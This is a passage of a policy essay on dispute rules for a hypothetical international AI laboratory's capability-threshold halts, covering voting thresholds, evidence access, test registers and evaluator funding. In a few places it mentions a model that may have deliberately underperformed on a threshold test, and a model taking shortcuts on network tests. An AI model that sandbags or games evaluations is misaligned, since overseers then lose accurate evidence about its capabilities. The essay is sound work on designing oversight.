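A simple majority would work as well as any other rule if every member judged the evidence honestly, but it fails when half the members have a stake in continuing. Reverse consensus easily withstands those members, but it also leaves 72% of faulty findings in place. Requiring nine of the twelve votes to reject a finding, the same three-quarters share as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, does well in all three columns.

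Under this rule, however, if four members stood to gain from a halt and never voted to reject a finding, the other eight could not overturn even an obvious mistake. The invented percentages also make every rule look better than it would be in practice, because real governments copy their allies' votes and may not understand the evidence. A retest by the panel would be a better remedy for a faulty finding than any vote.

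### When the losing side may try again

Limits on reopening a decision are meant to stop a company that has lost one argument from starting another. When the European Commission itself designates a model as posing systemic risk, the developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

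The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has a stricter rule. A state can ask the court to revise a judgment only after discovering a decisive fact that neither the state nor the court knew at the time, and only if the state did not miss that fact through carelessness. The state must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. The court can require the state to obey the judgment before it considers the request. No state has yet obtained a revision this way.

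These rules would prevent a common delaying tactic, in which a critic holds back an objection until the previous one has failed. For example, the joint laboratory's chief engineer could not raise the leaked projects in March and then wait until June to raise a marking error if both had been in the records since February.

The same rules could keep a real mistake in place. Suppose an engineer proves, a week after a halt begins, that a software fault had doubled the model's score. Under a six-month wait, the laboratory would still stay closed for nearly half a year, which would cost the company about $240 million at the invented figure of $40 million a month. A six-month wait is tolerable in the AI Act because designation adds duties rather than halting work. A halt rule would need to allow decisive new evidence to be considered at once, perhaps with the International Court's condition that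 the critic could not have found it sooner.

The AI Act's six-month wait applies to a particular model, and AI is progressing so quickly that a developer may replace that model before the wait is over. A developer could also retrain a model slightly, rename it and argue that the old finding no longer applies. A charter that carried findings over to untested successors would prevent this.

### One dispute under two rulebooks

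Suppose the joint laboratory's panel correctly reports a crossing, but the company that sells its models objects that projects were leaked and disputes the marking. Under either of two hypothetical rulebooks, training continues until the dispute ends.

Under the loose rules, each objection starts only after the previous step ends, and every member must accept the finding. Under the tight rules, critics have 14 days to raise all their objections, and the panel then has 30 days to run one retest that addresses them all. The finding then stands unless the council overturns it within seven days by nine votes out of twelve.

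| Step | Loose rules | Tight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to leaked projects | 30 days | 14 days for all objections |
| Retest | 60 days | 30 days |
| Objection to the marking | 30 days | Already raised |
| Outside review of the method | 90 days | None |
| Council decision | 60 days | 7 days |
| Total | 270 days | 51 days |
| Growth in time horizons, doubling every 3.6 months | 5.7 times | 1.4 times |

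The growth figures are based on 30-day months. With METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, they would be 2.4 and 1.2. Under either estimate, a finding made under the tight rules would still describe something close to the laboratory's newest model when the halt began.

The tight rules also make delay unprofitable. With the earlier figures, the company loses money on any dispute shorter than three and a quarter months, so if it expected to lose, it would be better off accepting the finding than arguing for 51 days.

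No single rule is enough to prevent delay. If every member still had to accept the finding, one government could block it after day 51. If critics could raise new objections after the retest, the company could save its strongest one until then. An appeal to a tribunal with no judges would stall the finding indefinitely, even if all the other rules were followed.

However, some honest objections would need more than 51 days. Thirty days is too short to retest with a new set of projects or a larger human comparison, which would take 10 to 12 weeks by the earlier estimates. A member state with two AI specialists might also need most of the 14 days just to read the report.

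Other flaws come to light late. A researcher might notice on day 20 that a solution had been on an obscure website before training began. Or the panel might report that a model was below the threshold, and someone might later find signs that it had deliberately underperformed. A strict rule against reopening findings after the deadline would then keep a dangerous model running.

How much this matters depends on how good the panel's tests are. Suppose one finding in ten has a flaw serious enough to reverse it, and critics discover 60% of these flaws in time under the tight rules and 95% under the loose ones. Out of 100 findings, an average of 4 faulty ones would then stand under the tight rules and 0.5 under the loose rules. If new evidence ends each mistaken halt after six months, the tight rules would lead to 21 more months of wrongly halted training than the loose ones.

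In return, the other 90 findings take effect 219 days sooner. That prevents about 657 months of training beyond the threshold, or 31 months for each month of training halted by mistake. The members would prefer the loose rules only if they considered a month of mistaken halt more than 31 times as bad as a month of dangerous training.

If half of all findings were faulty, the ratio would fall from 31 to about 3.5. The members might then reasonably want more time for objections, at least until the panel had better tests. They could also keep the 51 days for most disputes and let the panel extend the retest once, by a fixed period, if it could not test an objection in 30 days. The company would have to explain which experiment needed the extra time and how the result could change the finding.

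## Rules on who tests, who pays and who sees the data

A 51-day timetable does little good if the company that a finding would harm chooses the testers, pays them and keeps the logs, because it can then shape the evidence before anyone can object. Health and trade bodies have spent decades writing rules about who may take part in an assessment, who may repeat it, and what happens to a party that withholds data.

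### Keeping an industry out of the room

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The WHO guidelines on the article are based on the premise that the industry's conflict with public health is "fundamental and irreconcilable". Under the guidelines, governments should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, hold those meetings in public where possible, and keep company employees off any body that sets tobacco policy. They should treat state-owned tobacco companies the same way as private ones.

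The article binds the treaty's members, but the guidelines only "encourage" them to apply the details. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) cites an earlier analysis which found that governments had carried out 16% of the recommendations. In Uganda, for example, officials outside the health ministry widely saw the rule as that ministry's job. STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* (2025) reports that protection got worse in 46 of 90 countries over two years and better in 34. Anti-tobacco campaigners score the countries using public information, so some of the change may reflect what they happened to notice.

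Tobacco companies that cannot enter the treaty's conferences can still work through governments that can. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* describes how British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International attended a meeting with the Honduran government to coordinate the country's position before the November 2025 conference. A group of Brazilian legislators and tobacco organizations travelled to Geneva, failed to get into the sessions, and instead met several times with Brazil's representative to the UN. Some of them spoke for farmers who could lose their living, a fair concern to raise with one's own government. But the public finds it harder to follow lobbying in many capitals than at one conference.

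A rule this strict would be a poor fit for the joint laboratory. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas AI has large benefits, and the developers know more about their model than anyone else. A panel that refused to hear from them might never have learned about the eight leaked projects. The point about state-owned companies still applies, because the member states own the laboratory and so have a stake in the outcome too.

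### Experts who may speak but not vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has a less drastic rule. IARC asks groups of scientists to judge whether a substance can cause cancer, and nobody with a conflict of interest may be a full member of a group. IARC can still invite such people as specialists, who may share what they know but may not write the assessment of the evidence or help decide the classification. Companies can send observers.

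In March 2015 one of these groups classed glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Monsanto had started planning its response before the group met. An internal document from February, later released through lawsuits, included a plan to "orchestrate outcry" over the decision. Republicans in the US Congress later questioned American funding for IARC. Critics also pointed to Christopher Portier, an invited specialist who worked part-time for an environmental group and soon afterwards became a paid consultant to lawyers for people suing over the weedkiller. They were right to raise Portier's interests, which show that conflicts of interest can also arise outside industry. But the rule worked as intended, because Portier had no vote.

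Critics had a stronger objection to IARC's rule of considering only publicly available results. The group's chairman, Aaron Blair, knew of unpublished data from a large study of American farm workers that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer, and he later testified that those data would have made the classification less likely. The rule stops anyone from swaying a group with results that outsiders can't check. In AI, where developers hold most of the evidence, the same rule would leave a panel with very little to assess.

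### When disclosure makes bad advice more persuasive

Many organizations exclude nobody and only ask experts to declare their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this kind of disclosure with jars of coins. Some participants guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, who had better information about the jar, advised them. In two versions of the experiment, the advisers earned more when the guess was too high.

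Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not. The people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, so disclosure left the advisers better off and the people it was meant to protect worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that having given a warning made them feel freer to mislead.

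*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a different way for disclosure to fail. Participants chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers gained only if the participant picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended it without revealing their interest, 52% of participants followed the advice. When they revealed it, 81% did, even though they trusted the advice less. Participants felt that refusing would look like an accusation of corruption. They resisted the advice much better if somebody else told them about the conflict, if they could choose in private, or if they had time to think.

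These were games between strangers for small prizes, and a minister with a staff of analysts should do better. Cain and Banker acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that other experiments found disclosure helpful, but reply that those experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because journalists and rival experts can use it to decide what to check. The joint laboratory's secretariat could announce each expert's interests itself, some days before the council votes, so that members don't have to reject an expert's advice moments after hearing the expert disclose a conflict.

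### Retesting the Six Cities study

A party that distrusts an assessor can ask someone else to repeat the work. The best-known case concerns the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA relied on that study, and on a larger one by the American Cancer Society, to justify new limits on fine particles in the air.

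Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* says that protesters in Washington handed out fliers accusing Harvard of hiding "secret" data. Douglas Dockery, the study's lead author, told Congress that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Both sides had a reasonable case. The limits would be expensive, so outsiders should have been able to check the evidence for them. But the participants had let researchers track their health for 16 years without agreeing to let lobbyists read their files.

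In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines, 28 of them at the time. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) explains how the institute tried to satisfy both sides. It appointed an oversight panel and barred anyone affiliated with either of the studies being reanalyzed from joining. The panel picked a Canadian team from 13 applicants, and the team put its plan of analysis out for public comment. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, kept the data in a secure computing facility, and had to return or dispose of every copy afterwards. Harvard's researchers answered questions but took no part in the reanalysis.

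The team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It put the extra mortality in the most polluted of the six cities at 28%, close to Harvard's 26%, and obtained 18% instead of 17% for the Cancer Society study. It then tried other statistical models and added variables missing from the original analyses. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it was weaker in some of the new analyses. In the Six Cities data, the link shrank substantially, but remained statistically significant, when the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the study. In the Cancer Society data, it shrank when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities.

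The reanalysis took 39 months, ending in July 2000. Choosing the people and negotiating access to the data took the first 11. The EPA's limits remained in place throughout, although industry was fighting them in court, so the critics did not win a suspension just by asking for a retest. For AI, 39 months would be far too slow, because time horizons would grow more than a thousandfold in that time if they kept doubling every 3.6 months. But the founders of a joint laboratory could avoid a delay like the first 11 months by appointing a retest team and agreeing its terms of access before any dispute began.

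A week later, a commentary on Fox News called the matching numbers "hardly a surprise", since the team had used essentially the same methods, and complained that the team had not allowed for factors such as diet. The criticism of the methods doesn't take account of the team's alternative models. But only a new study, not a reanalysis of old data, can allow for factors that the original researchers never measured. In 2017 researchers affiliated with Harvard used records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and again found that fine particles raised mortality, even at levels below the legal limit, as Harvard Magazine (2018) reported.

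### Data rules that serve delay

The demand for Harvard's data was part of a broader campaign for rules on the quality of government science. In December 2000 Congress attached a short provision, now known as the Data Quality Act, to a large spending bill. The provision lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. That is hard to object to, since agencies make mistakes and should fix them.

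Companies and trade groups soon became its main users. In 2004 the Washington Post counted 39 petitions with potentially broad effects on policy, 32 of them from regulated industries, business groups or their lobbyists. One such petition concerned the weedkiller atrazine, which some studies had found disrupted frogs' hormones. The petitioners argued that the EPA could not rely on those studies because it had not yet validated any test for hormone disruption. The EPA then accepted that it could not yet regulate atrazine for disrupting hormones. An AI developer could make the same argument about long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI has admitted it has no robust test.

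The law is also one-sided, because it lets companies challenge what an agency publishes but gives agencies no way to challenge what companies keep private.

The EPA went further under President Trump's first administration, when its head, Scott Pruitt, revived the complaint about "secret science" and proposed a transparency rule in 2018. The final version, published on 6 January 2021, required the agency to give more weight to studies whose underlying data were available for independent validation. Many health researchers had promised their participants privacy, as Harvard had, and feared that the agency would discount their work. The administrator could exempt particular studies, which let a political appointee decide which studies with private data would get full weight.

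The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had classified it as internal procedure so that it could take effect at once. A federal judge in Montana rejected that classification on 27 January and vacated the rule on 1 February, at the new administration's request, without deciding whether it would have been good for science. The rule's supporters were right that research deserves more trust when others can check it. But the Six Cities reanalysis had already shown that an independent team could check private data without publishing them. A rule that fully accepted such checks would have served the supporters' principle without putting decades of health research at risk.

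In 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which directs agencies to base decisions on reproducible and transparent research. Agencies could apply such standards to AI in ways that exclude much of the evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The comments contained 4,451 citations of research articles, and 42% of these were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. An agency that counted only peer-reviewed research would have ignored those preprints and relied on older work, in a field where results go out of date within months.

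### What companies tell regulators

Tran and colleagues also found that, in comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organizations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

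These results don't fit well with the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues remark that the companies' thin evidence conflicts with their own calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The citation count can't establish an intent to delay, since a company may cite little because it is describing its own products or because it leaves the legal and official sources to its trade association. The study also doesn't judge the quality of the citations or cover private meetings.

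Asking for comments seems to be a weak way to get evidence out of companies, because a developer's most important evidence is its models, logs and unpublished tests, and the developer has no duty to put any of those in a public comment. An assessor who needs them must be able to demand them and have some recourse if the developer refuses.

### When a party refuses to hand over evidence

One answer is *adverse inference*, concluding that withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. A 1999 dispute at the World Trade Organization shows both the idea and how easily it can fail. Brazil claimed that a Canadian state lender was subsidising sales of regional jets. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for the terms on which the lender had financed an American airline's purchase, and Canada refused to provide them.

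Canada's reasons were that Brazil first had to make a convincing case from other evidence, and that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. The WTO's appeal judges rejected both. They pointed out that a panel may need the evidence to tell whether there is a case, and that a government can't decide for itself whether there is one. Canada had proposed the secrecy procedures itself, the panel had adopted them with one change, and Canada had then asked the appeal judges to use the same procedures.

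The judges ruled that governments have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information and that panels may draw adverse inferences when governments don't. They stressed that such an inference is ordinary reasoning from the facts, including the refusal itself, and not a punishment. Canada had broken this duty, but the panel had declined to draw an adverse inference, and the judges let that decision stand. They wrote that they "might well have concluded" that the missing information was damaging, but that Brazil had not done enough to compel the panel to agree, so Canada won the point.

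The joint laboratory's founders could avoid that outcome by specifying in the charter what the panel must infer when a company withholds evidence. Suppose the company that sells the laboratory's models says its staff helped the model with two of the 21 projects it completed. That would reverse the finding, and only the company has the logs. The charter could require the panel to count both projects as completed without help if the company does not produce the logs within seven days, so that it would gain nothing by refusing.

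However, how much the panel can infer from a refusal depends on the reasons for it. Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 40% chance that some missing logs would damage the company. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented figures to show how far a refusal should change that estimate.

| Protection for the company's secrets | Refuses if the logs are damaging | Refuses if they are harmless | Panel's estimate after a refusal |
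|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 47% |
| Some | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Supervised access, agreed in advance | 50% | 5% | 87% |

The panel learns little from a company's refusal to hand over logs if doing so would expose valuable secrets, because innocent companies will often refuse too. If the company can show the logs safely, it has few innocent reasons to refuse.

The inference can also be unfair to a company that never kept the logs or lost them by accident, so the charter would need to specify which records the company must keep and for how long. Without that duty, a company that feared what its logs might show could stop making them.

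### Secrecy and supervised access

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. If someone copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the developer could not get the copy back. Detailed results from tests of a model's hacking or biological skills might help an attacker. Rivals who read a company's research logs might learn methods that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to find.

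These concerns justify controlling how assessors see the evidence, but seldom justify withholding it. The Six Cities team examined thousands of people's health records without publishing them. AI assessors could similarly run the model and read the logs on the developer's machines, inside its secure building, and leave with only their notes and scores. The developer would keep the weights and could watch the assessors work.

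A developer that supervises an assessment has some power over the result. It can grant passwords slowly, limit computing power or watch which questions the assessors ask. It may also control what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. A neutral referee with security clearance could rule on disputed redactions within a few days, and might approve a sentence saying that the redacted material supports the finding, even when that material has to stay secret.

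Supervised access does not help much when the host government keeps foreign assessors out on security grounds. Where the fear of espionage is real, the members could address it by agreeing each year on a pool of cleared assessors from several countries, before anyone knows which model the assessors will examine.

### Fixing the test before the results are known

Even with access to the model, people can still disagree about how to test it. The number of attempts that must succeed on each project can determine whether the joint laboratory's model crosses the threshold. If the panel chooses that number after seeing the scores, half the members will suspect it of choosing the number to get the result it wanted. A *protocol* written before the test can settle the number of attempts, the rule for counting successes, the tools, the marking, the human comparison and the procedure for replacing leaked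 projects. The Six Cities team similarly published its plan before doing the analysis.

If the panel published the whole test, the developer could train the model to pass or fail it. The panel could instead publish the rules, keep the projects secret, and release a digital fingerprint of the project files, a short code computed from the files that would change if they were altered. When the panel later released the projects, anyone could confirm that it had not swapped them.

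No protocol anticipates everything, as GPT-5.3-Codex's shortcuts on OpenAI's network tests showed. A panel needs permission to depart from the protocol when something unforeseen happens, as long as it explains why and reports the results both with and without the departure.

### Counting every run

Even with a protocol for the official test, a developer can run hundreds of others and publish only the reassuring ones. A *register* of test runs is meant to prevent this selective reporting. The developer would have to enter each test before it starts, with the model version, settings and purpose, and add the score afterwards.

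Medicine has used such registers for more than twenty years. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease published before 2000 had reported a benefit on their main measure. Of 25 later trials, whose researchers had to register that measure in advance, only two did. The fall is steep enough to suggest that researchers had often chosen their main measure after seeing the data, although other things also changed in those years. For example, changes in ordinary heart treatment may have left less room for a new drug to help.

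Medical registers suffer from weak enforcement. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year of completion. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of the trials due to report had met that deadline, and that regulators had not fined anyone.

AI developers run far more tests than drug companies do. OpenAI's search for the Medicare breach covered billions of evaluation and training runs, so no one could fill in a form for each. The computers that run the models would have to make the entries automatically, and the panel could check a random sample in detail. Developers would also argue about what counts as a test. An engineer who tries a hacking task for ten minutes to see whether the software works is not running an evaluation, but a company could call an unwelcome evaluation a software check. Recording everything and sorting it later would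 avoid that argument, but would require storing a lot of uninteresting data.

### Who pays the evaluators

Loewenstein and colleagues mention accounting firms that audited companies such as Enron while selling them consulting services, and credit-rating agencies that worked for the firms whose bonds they rated. An AI evaluator hired by a developer has the same conflict of interest. Suppose its contract is worth $5 million a year, and it thinks an alarming report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. An honest but alarming report would then cost it an expected $2 million a year, even if nobody threatened it.

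A *pooled levy* would break that link. Every developer above a certain size would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its computing power, and the fund's managers would assign evaluators to models. Developers could neither choose nor dismiss their evaluators. The nearest working precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which has both public and industry funding and an independent board.

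Pooling does not remove every bias. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller levy, much as governments use budgets to weaken international bodies. Evaluators might also learn that frightening reports lead to larger budgets. Fixing the levy for several years at a time would reduce both temptations. The fund would also need rules on personal ties, because a levy would not stop evaluators from sharing an office or a circle of friends with a developer's staff.

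### What exists in December 2026

Evaluators such as METR have started to work inside AI companies, but mostly on terms that the companies set and can change. Amodei's November plan would require such evaluators by law. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some models before release. They have an advantage over private evaluators because they do not depend on a developer for income, but their governments may want national companies to succeed.

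Laws are beginning to require outside checks. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and found that none fully required independent risk assessments of advanced models. In July 2026 Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the time horizons METR measures kept growing at their recent rate, they would increase about thirtyfold between the law's passage and the start of 2028. Annual audits are also too infrequent to settle a dispute over one model, though they could show whether a company keeps the records that a faster assessor would need.

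Employees may be the only people who know that a company has left a test off its register or deleted a log. Ezell and Bucknall include whistleblower protection and limits on confidentiality among their policy options. California's SB 53 adds protections for some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden result might have to rely on older, more general laws.
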